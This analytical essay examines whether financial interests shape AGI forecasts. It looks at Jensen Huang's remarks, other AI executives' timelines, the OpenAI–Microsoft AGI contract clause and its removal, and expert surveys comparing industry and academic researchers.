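Later in September, Huang told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called predictions of an AI catastrophe by then irresponsible and said the people making them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he didn't know what those were. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, also reports his view that safety is mainly an engineering problem. Huang wanted the authorities to hold AI companies to existing laws before lawmakers rushed to write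 new ones. He suspected the companies calling for regulation really wanted relief from the laws that already applied to them.

Huang was more guarded about the pace of development than one headline suggested. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* quotes "as fast as we can" in its title but omits his qualification, reported by Hong, "but not faster than we should". Huang also said that the industry must not compromise safety. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, sees a hardening of his position. A few weeks before, President Trump had telephoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't use the word himself, and he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina was writing before CBS broadcast the full interview. The change looks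 smaller when the qualification is included, because both answers leave each company to judge when it is going too fast.

Huang's position did harden with the figure of zero, however. Calling a prediction unscientific criticises the evidence for it, whereas zero leaves no room for error, and no evidence about a new technology could justify complete certainty. The figure may simply be how Huang says "no", since he had also used it in March for the chance of agents building Nvidia, though it could be read as salesmanship.

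### Salesmanship or belief

Nvidia's interest in selling chips could explain the whole pattern. The company does best if the public believes that AI is powerful, safe and urgent, because regulation or a slowdown could cost it orders. Huang said something close to that in September. The same interest would also explain why he differs from some of his customers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for slower development of the most capable models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved towards that position. A leading developer might gain from a slowdown that held back its rivals, whereas Nvidia sells to nearly all of them.

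Huang's interest in selling chips could explain why he would say either that AGI has arrived or that it doesn't matter, so both statements give this explanation little support. His remarks that seemed to work against Nvidia could have counted against it, such as his admission in 2023 that AI couldn't reason and his comment in 2024 about needing fewer chips. But both remarks are mild, and he made them before he began saying that AGI was here.

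Sincere belief explains the content of his statements about equally well, provided that he means something modest by AGI. Software that passes exams and might produce a hit app could exist today without threatening anyone's survival. Huang's other opinions fit this reading. On Fridman's podcast he predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers, which someone who thought machines could already do nearly all human work would be unlikely to expect. He also complained that alarmist forecasts about AI replacing radiologists had scared people away from a profession that now has a shortage. He said this six months before the CBS interview, so he didn't invent his dislike of alarming predictions for it.

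Listeners may not notice how little Huang means by "AGI". The claim that AGI has arrived is exciting because most people take the term to mean a machine that can do almost anything a person can, but the claim that there is no danger is easiest to defend if the term means much less. Nvidia benefits from this confusion whether or not Huang intends it.

Huang's wording is better evidence of a commercial motive than his opinions are. He named the chips and announced the next 400,000, which a disinterested admirer of GPT-6 Astra would have had little reason to do. An engineer proud of his product might have done the same, so these details show that Huang was promoting Nvidia, but not that he doubted what he wrote. The timing of his statements is less useful evidence. They coincided with a conference, an investor call and a customer's launch, but the head of a company that size is always close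 to some such event. Someone else raised the subject in four of the five cases. The exception, the September post, was also the most promotional.

Huang's account of how he works suggests that his beliefs are hard to separate from his efforts to persuade others. He told Fridman that he reasons about a future until it becomes "so convincing, there's no way it won't happen". He also said that he uses every opportunity to shape what his board, employees and partners believe, often after he has made up his own mind. Nvidia depends on other companies to build its technology into their products, and he said, "I can't do what I do without having convinced them first." He comes close to describing the self-fulfilling forecast, but motivated belief would look much the same.

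Huang has acted on his beliefs at great cost to Nvidia. Around two decades ago, the company added CUDA, its system for general-purpose computing, to the graphics chips it sold to gamers. By Huang's account, this raised the cost of the chips by 50% and used up the company's gross profit, and its market value then fell from perhaps $7 billion to about $1.5 billion. The bet took a decade to pay off. This makes a cynical view of Huang less plausible, although the bet was on demand for computing, not on when AGI would arrive.

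### What one speaker's record can show

A change in Huang's forecasts is weak evidence of bias because the technology changed too. In 2023 he said that AI couldn't reason. By September 2026 he was responding to much better models, and a careful observer with no shares in Nvidia might also have moved from "within five years" to "now", at least under a loose definition of AGI. To measure the effect of his stake, one would need to compare his forecasts with those of someone who had the same knowledge and personality but no financial interest in selling chips.

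Forecasts by other chip executives are limited evidence of how selling chips affects a forecast. Masayoshi Son, who expected AGI by 2030, heads SoftBank, which controls the chip designer Arm. But SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI, so his forecast can't show the effect of selling chips alone. His date is also hard to compare with Huang's unless both men mean the same thing by AGI. Even if every chip executive gave an early date, they might be relying on the same customer orders rather than being influenced by their interest in selling chips.

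Huang's departure offers a partial test of whether his position influenced what he said about AGI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, attributes it to a scandal unrelated to his views on AGI. Had he resigned because he lost faith in AI, any change in his statements could reflect that loss of faith rather than his leaving the job. Nvidia has also ruled out his return as chief executive, according to Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026), so he no longer has that job to protect or regain. If he now began to describe AGI as distant or dangerous, it would suggest that the position had influenced his earlier statements. If he kept saying the same things, that would be less informative, since he may still own a large stake in Nvidia and people are often reluctant to retract a well-known claim.

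## What AI developers have said about AGI, and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

The developers that buy Nvidia's chips provide a better test than Huang of whether financial interests affect AGI forecasts. Several people hold similar jobs at rival companies, all of them have talked about when AGI will come, and most of their companies' fundraising dates are public. OpenAI also once had a contract under which the arrival of AGI would have cost Microsoft, its largest investor, a lot of money. The companies removed that provision in April 2026, and four months later OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era".

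### Dates, definitions and stakes

| Speaker | Forecast, and when he gave it | What he meant | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Near-term" (February 2026) | Unclear; he calls AGI a poorly defined term | Heads a company that raises tens of billions of dollars at a time |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Already here (September 2026) | He left this to his listeners | President of the same company, which was reportedly months from selling shares to the public |
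| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 (March 2025) | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Heads a company that was raising money and lobbying the government |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Two to three years (October 2026) | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Heads Google's AI laboratory and a drug company with outside investors |
| Elon Musk, xAI | End of 2026, or 2027 (January 2026) | AI smarter than any one human | Controls a company that had just raised $20 billion |
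| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Several years, if not a decade (2024) | Human-level AI | Employee of a large developer; now has his own company |

Altman's statements are the hardest to turn into a date. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Late that year he said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. In February 2026 he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", which suggests it had not yet been built. He seems to have been using at least two definitions. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so his stake is less direct than a shareholder's, but his job and his standing depend on the company's success.

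Amodei's company, Anthropic, gave the most precise date. In March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its plans for AI, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has now begun. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer the way an office worker does, and work on a task alone for hours, days or weeks. In the same document, Anthropic asked for far more electricity for data centres and tighter controls on chip exports, and a near date made both requests sound more urgent. But it also asked the government to test powerful models for dangers, which could have slowed Anthropic down. Amodei had also already given a similar date. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cites a forecast he made in Davos two months earlier, when he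 said he expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task in two or three years.

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he predicted superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, in five or six years. In April 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human within two years, and in January 2026 he expected it by the end of that year or in 2027. His forecasts since 2024 have therefore kept the milestone one or two years away. During this period xAI, which has since merged into his rocket company SpaceX, raised money repeatedly.

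LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta for most of this period, was the best-known skeptic in a comparable job. He argued that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, would never reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Meta was spending heavily on LLMs, so this was close to a statement against interest. He left in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build systems that understand the physical world. His argument against LLMs is now also a reason to invest in his company. AMI Labs doesn't expect to have a product to sell for about five years, so it would struggle to raise money from anyone who thought LLMs would produce AGI in two years.

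LeCun held his view long before he had this stake, so the stake can't have caused it. But selection affects skeptics too, because people who think LLMs are a dead end are the ones who start companies to build something else, just as people who think AGI is near start companies to build it. His opinion is probably as well informed as it was at Meta, but outsiders can no longer assume he has something to lose by expressing it.

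### How far Hassabis has moved

Hassabis has given many AGI forecasts under a fairly stable definition. He means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, as 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports. He has also proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In October 2026 he told the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer". In headlines, AGI drew steadily closer, from five to ten years away, to three to five, to two to three. Each range counts from the day he gave it, so the trend looks different when the ranges are converted to calendar dates.

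| When he spoke | Forecast | Years this implies | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Early 2029 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Autumn 2032 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Spring 2029 |

His midpoint has moved forward by almost three and a half years since March 2025, but back by about three months since January 2025. A writer can therefore choose a starting point to support either the claim that the heads of AI companies keep shortening their timelines or the claim that they don't. Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures, and that some report longer windows from early 2026. Part of the movement may be noise, because someone who answers the same question at many conferences won't always choose the same round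 numbers.

His change between June and October 2026 is harder to dismiss, since it brought the midpoint more than a year nearer in four months.

### What Hassabis told Axios

In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity", a supposed point after which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. In a later interview, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 possible, because of growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He also said he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare with more urgency, which was "partly why I use some of the terms I used", and called those terms "a little bit provocative".

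Hassabis's remark was about his own choice of words, and he didn't mention the dates that other executives give. Tech Jacks Solutions' *How to Read AGI Timeline Forecasts as Compliance and Investment Signals* misreported it as an acknowledgment that the forecasts of AI company heads are "deliberate policy pressure instruments". The same article contrasts company heads who need investors with LeCun, whom it places at Meta and calls the least dependent on a story about near AGI. By then LeCun had left Meta and raised a billion dollars for a rival approach.

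Hassabis chose striking language for its effect on listeners, and someone willing to do that might also say 2029 when his best guess is 2030. If he did, the motive he described was political, since he wanted economists to take AI seriously. Public spirit can distort a date as easily as greed can, and disclosing his shareholdings would not correct that distortion. He used the same phrase at Stanford in June, where McDowell (2026) reports that he also worried about a "race to the bottom" among AI laboratories and called for "smart regulation". An early date would also strengthen the case for regulation.

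### Do the dates follow the money?

Tech Jacks Solutions also argues that forecasts of near AGI tend to accompany or precede big funding cycles, and advises investors to check for this pattern. The next table applies that check to thirteen cases. A case fits the pattern if the leader gave an earlier date for AGI, or made a stronger claim about it, within about three months of a large financing event at a company he runs.

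| Financing event | What the leader said about timing | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI raises $6 billion, May 2024 | Seven weeks before, Musk moves his date from 2028–29 to 2025–26 | Yes |
| OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, October 2024 | Nine days before, Altman writes that superintelligence may be "a few thousand days" away, hardly sooner than the ten years he gave in 2023 | Unclear |
| OpenAI and partners announce the Stargate data-centre project, January 2025 | Two weeks before, Altman says that OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Yes |
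| Anthropic raises $3.5 billion, March 2025 | Three days later, Anthropic gives the White House a firmer version of a date Amodei had already suggested | Unclear |
| Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug company, raises $600 million, March 2025 | Two weeks before, Hassabis gives a longer range than in January | No |
| xAI raises $20 billion, January 2026 | Musk's date has slipped to 2026–27 | No |
| Anthropic raises $30 billion, February 2026 | Amodei's earliest date is 2027, no sooner than a year before | No |
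| OpenAI raises $110 billion, February 2026 | Altman calls AGI "near-term", having already said "we built AGI" | No |
| AMI Labs raises $1.03 billion, March 2026 | LeCun stays skeptical of LLMs | No |
| Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion, May 2026 | Hassabis says that 2029 is possible | Yes |
| OpenAI reportedly prepares to go public, autumn 2026 | Brockman announces the "AGI era" | Yes |
| None | Hassabis shortens his range to two to three years, October 2026 | No |
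| Anthropic goes public, November 2026 | In September, Amodei gives a short date for a different milestone | Unclear |

Of the thirteen cases, four fit, six don't and three are unclear. That would be weak support even under a strict rule, and this rule is generous, because a company that raises money every six months is never more than three months from a funding round, so any change in its forecast date will fall close to one. A different selection of cases would also give a different count, because leaders speak so often that a determined reader can usually find a remark that shifts the date in the expected direction.

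Model releases also make it harder to tell whether fundraising influences forecasts. Musk's April 2024 forecast came eleven days after xAI announced a new model, Grok-1.5. Altman wrote his January 2025 post about two weeks after OpenAI revealed o3, a model trained to reason through problems in steps, which scored far higher in mathematics and science than earlier models. In May 2026 Hassabis talked about the progress of AI agents and called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning shot. Brockman made his announcement at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. A much better model gives an honest forecaster a reason to expect AGI sooner. It also gives investors a reason to pay more, and companies would rather raise money after a success than before one. Shorter timelines would therefore coincide with funding rounds even if no executive ever slanted a forecast.

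Comparing several companies helps a little. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all became more confident in the winter of 2024–25. Google funds DeepMind, so Hassabis was not preparing for a funding round for the laboratory, and the shared shift suggests that reasoning models impressed all three. But they listen to one another, and Hassabis had returned to a longer range by March.

The companies may still be biased despite the poor fit. A company that is always about to raise money always has a reason to sound optimistic, and comparing dates would not reveal a constant bias. Musk's forecasts, always a year or two ahead, are what one would expect from an executive with that incentive, but also from one who is sincere and always too optimistic.

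The plainest example of a forecast made while asking for money came at the press conference announcing Stargate, where Masayoshi Son, whose company SoftBank was one of the main backers, said AGI was "coming very, very soon". *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes him at the start and argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is a good test of that argument because the companies had to write down a definition.

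### The AGI clause

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter, published a year before the investment, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The concession probably seemed minor to Microsoft when AGI seemed far-fetched, but by 2025 the company had invested more than $13 billion.

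Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, which was a reasonable worry because OpenAI would benefit from the declaration.

A later agreement between the companies defined AGI by profit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the charter's definition and points out that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Commentators found the definition absurd, and it is absurd as a description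 of intelligence, because a system could earn $100 billion from advertisements while matching human ability at few tasks, and a true AGI that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing. But the definition protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't end the partnership until the early investors could expect to get their money. The companies could still disagree about whether OpenAI had met it, since "the ability to generate" profits is a matter of opinion until OpenAI earns them.

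While the two companies argued over the clause, their opinions of the technology matched their interests, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. OpenAI executives including Altman believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Nadella called claims of AGI "senseless benchmark hacking" and said that the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year, according to Reuters. Both sides could still have been sincere, because OpenAI's staff saw new models first and Microsoft's customers were still working out how to use the older ones.

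The clause then changed twice.

| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Its rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to an independent expert panel | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and access to secret research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

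Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its access to research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. The timing favoured Microsoft. OpenAI needed its consent to become a more ordinary company, and could have lost up to $10 billion if the conversion had not gone through by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. The panel therefore shows how badly OpenAI needed a deal, and is not evidence that either company had changed its mind about how close AGI was.

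A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Reuters reported that Microsoft received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue and that this share would essentially disappear with AGI. OpenAI's revenue later in 2026 ran at about $50 billion a year, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $10 billion a year. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and would have recovered a little over a quarter of this through its shares. The rest would have gone to OpenAI's other owners, just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

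In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Two months later they abandoned it. OpenAI (2026) announced that payments to Microsoft would now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Microsoft's licence is also no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell its models through Amazon and other cloud companies. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

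Reuters compares the episode with catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Early versions had vague terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane took five years to settle. Issuers then moved to triggers that anyone can measure, such as the wind speed at a particular place. OpenAI and Microsoft tried a profit figure and then a panel before they gave up. Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at risk could not find a definition of AGI that both wanted to keep. That is a reason to be wary of any forecast that uses the term without defining it.

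### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI with GPT-6 Astra, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". But Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites the Washington Post as quoting him saying, "I think we're there."

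One reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman answered that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He also called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI saw no harm in using it as one.

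OpenAI executives gave conflicting accounts of AGI around the time of the launch. One said it had arrived. Days before the launch, Altman had told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hermes, 2026, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*). Another executive said that week that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system for internal use by the end of 2026, four months later, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*.

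The definitions in circulation at the launch also differ. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, measures the claim against the charter's "most economically valuable work", which is a harder test. Astra could format a legal contract, lay out a circuit board and help improve a result about prime numbers, but Fried notes that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle such tasks in the real world without serious mistakes. A model released that day to a limited set of organisations can't yet have shown that it outperforms people at most jobs. Within days, specialists in Australia disputed the claim in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that the term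 was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

IT之家's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026) reports that Brockman repeated the claim in a mid-September interview with the venture capital firm a16z. Huang, who had endorsed the claim three days after the launch, had a conflict of interest. His company sells AI chips, and its $30 billion share of OpenAI's February funding round, which ABI Research describes, also gave it a stake in OpenAI.

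### Before and after the clause

OpenAI made its most prominent claim about AGI four months after it had lost any contractual reason to make one. The clause in its Microsoft contract therefore can't explain that claim, at least not in the obvious way. If OpenAI had been talking about AGI because it wanted to escape from Microsoft, its claims should have been boldest while the clause was in force.

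The clause may explain the timing of OpenAI's announcement in a less obvious way, because it also gave OpenAI reasons to stay silent. Before October 2025, a formal declaration would have started a legal fight with the company that supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power. After that date, it would have gone to a panel of experts, who could have publicly rejected it. From April 2026, a declaration needed nobody's agreement and put no payment from Microsoft at risk. On this reading, OpenAI announced AGI when it did partly because the announcement no longer had legal consequences, and Brockman's reply about the contractual trigger suggests he had considered that change.

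Altman's remark on the podcast in late 2025 counts against this. He said "we built AGI" while the clause and the panel were both in place, and nothing happened. Evidently, only a formal declaration would have had serious consequences. Brockman's claim was still fairly casual, so it probably would have been safe under the old contract too.

Too much else changed between April and September for anyone to isolate the effect of the contract. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run and was much more capable than the spring models. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their own models in the same week, which gave OpenAI a reason to say something memorable. OpenAI was also getting closer to a stock market listing. PYMNTS's *Amazon’s $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* mentions earlier reports that it was aiming to list in the fourth quarter of 2026. The end of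 the clause removed one financial reason to declare AGI, but the planned listing strengthened another. Both the new model and the planned listing made a bolder claim more likely. To separate their effects, one would need to see OpenAI launch the same model under both contracts, or compare it with a rival that had an equally good model and no plans to sell shares.

Nobody seems to have compared Nadella's statements about AGI before and after April 2026, when he also lost a financial reason to doubt it. AGI can no longer end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. His doubts would look more sincere if he kept expressing them now that they don't protect that income, although Microsoft, as a large OpenAI shareholder, now has some reason to welcome claims of AGI.

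Brockman's statement that no contract depends on AGI any more may be incomplete. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due at once. The Information reported during the negotiations that the other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Filings that GeekWire examined show that Amazon can be forced to pay by either a public offering or a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition the companies have blacked out. Amazon must buy its remaining shares within five business days of a Mandatory Funding Event. If that event is the AGI milestone, a declaration of AGI that satisfied the contract would bring OpenAI up to $35 billion within about a week, more than three years' worth of the payments to Microsoft that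 the old clause would have ended. However, Amazon's lawyers are unlikely to have accepted a definition that OpenAI could meet just by telling the press it had reached AGI, and OpenAI can get the same money by going public.

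## Do people with a stake forecast differently, or worse? Surveys and track records

Executives choose when to talk about AGI and what they mean by it. In a survey, hundreds of people in companies and universities answer the same question, including people who would never have volunteered a date to a journalist. If a stake in AI pushes people towards early dates, industry researchers should expect advanced AI sooner than academics do.

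### Industry and academia

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. They wrote to 2,652 people in 2019 and analysed forecasts from 296. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. After adjusting for age, region, citations and the wording of the question, they found that academics expected a wait about 19% longer than other respondents did. On a wait of 41 years, from 2019 to 2060, that is nearly eight years. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data, runs from academics expecting human-level AI about six years sooner to 28 years later, so the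 difference is not statistically significant, and the survey could easily have missed a large one. Where respondents had studied and how the question was worded did seem to matter. However, Zhang and colleagues caution that none of the significant results would remain significant after a correction for testing so many characteristics.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, 15% of those they contacted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Grace and colleagues compared these dates by region, experience and citations, but not by employer. They did compare researchers in industry and academia on how such machines would affect humanity. The median researcher in industry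 gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, against 10% in academia, and the median in both groups was a 5% chance of human extinction. Researchers in industry were thus only very slightly more hopeful, which is the direction one would expect if having a stake influenced their answers.

The wording of the questions made far more difference. Respondents who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% typically chose one 17 years away, while the answers of those who had to give probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. A gap of a few years between the forecasts of people with different employers would be hard to detect among differences that large.

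The Forecasting Research Institute has made the broadest comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy staff. The researchers compared each pair of groups on 68 forecasts about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of the 408 comparisons. If the groups had held identical views, about 20 would have appeared by chance. The researchers conclude that the groups largely agree, and they question the popular belief that employees of AI companies are more optimistic.

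That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Half of the 408 comparisons don't involve industry, and the groups are small. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on one of the panel's surveys, 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists took part. With groups of that size, a test is likely to detect only gaps of about half a standard deviation or more. Experts estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Their answers varied so much that half a standard deviation was roughly 19 percentage points.

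Employment is also a rough guide to who has a stake. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 80% of respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% did both. If 30% of an industry group and 10% of an academic group owned shares that depend on AI, and owning them made people expect AGI ten years sooner, the two groups' averages would differ by only two years. None of these surveys could have detected that difference.

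Surveys are poorly suited to detecting strategic bias. Grace and colleagues promised to keep answers anonymous, and the institute's panel pays prizes for accuracy, so a researcher who exaggerates to investors has nothing to gain by exaggerating there. Motivated belief is sincere, so it should still appear in an anonymous survey. The lack of a gap is therefore weak evidence against motivated belief among ordinary staff, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what a chief executive says in public.

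The panel forecast AGI again in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics, and no obvious stake in AI. Their median was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'.

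| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Industry compared with academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 2060 | Tested; no significant difference |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Not reported for dates; very similar views on outcomes |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | 339 experts on the panel | No AGI date | Tested; few differences between groups |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | At least 264 experts and superforecasters | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | Not reported |

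### The people at the top

Company heads forecast differently from nearly everyone in these surveys. Murphy and colleagues quote Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, and summarise company leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel expected much slower progress. In 2025 its experts predicted, on average, that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", a scenario in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute at first called this a 23% chance of rapid progress. According to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, it changed the wording after a reader pointed out that the question had asked about the panel's opinions.

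Some of the gap of twenty years or more between company heads and the 2026 panel comes from the panel's strict definition. Several things could explain the rest: company heads hold far larger stakes in the companies than their staff do, they speak to investors instead of answering an anonymous survey, and many of them founded their companies because they expected AGI soon. Even within one organisation, Sarma and colleagues note, people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

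AI Impacts has found more direct evidence of selection. It compared groups within a collection of public predictions of human-level AI. People who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of the two groups and sixty years or more between the least optimistic. Most of the predictions date from before the current investment boom, when AGI was an unfashionable subject with little money in it, so owning shares can't explain much of the gap. Selection would produce such a gap, though greater knowledge of the subject could explain some of it.

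AI Impacts also compared surveys with predictions that people had volunteered in public. The surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later. The comparison is imperfect because different people answered different questions, but it suggests that a reader who learns about AGI only from people who volunteer predictions will expect it earlier than the field does.

### How well have past predictions done?

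Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala were the first to analyse that collection of predictions, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The collection contained 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the forecasters placed it 15 to 25 years after the time they were speaking, which is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that few people will remember to check. The predictions looked much the same whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open.

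Armstrong and Sotala's study casts doubt on experts in general, but it doesn't show whether a stake makes a forecaster worse, because it didn't sort the forecasters by what each one owned. Most predictions of AGI itself are still open, so a comparison of accuracy has to use narrower claims.

The next table shows scores for two such predictions from each of four company heads. Each prediction is about a milestone short of AGI, and either its deadline has passed or its outcome is already clear. Musk made his to reporters and at a Tesla investor event, Altman on his blog, Amodei on Lex Fridman's podcast and at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Hassabis in interviews.

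| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road", "for sure" | End of 2020 | Missed; Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |
| Amodei, November 2024 | AI will "probably" score 90% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software | November 2025 | Narrowly missed; the best models scored about 80% |
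| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for software in general; Amodei later said it was true within Anthropic |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Drugs designed by AI will "hopefully" be in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed; his drug company moved its target to the end of 2026 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind, working with mathematicians, is "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem | Mid-2026 | Apparently missed |
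| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Half right; companies used agents, mainly for programming, but few could show a material change in output |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can work out new insights will "likely" arrive | End of 2026 | Right |

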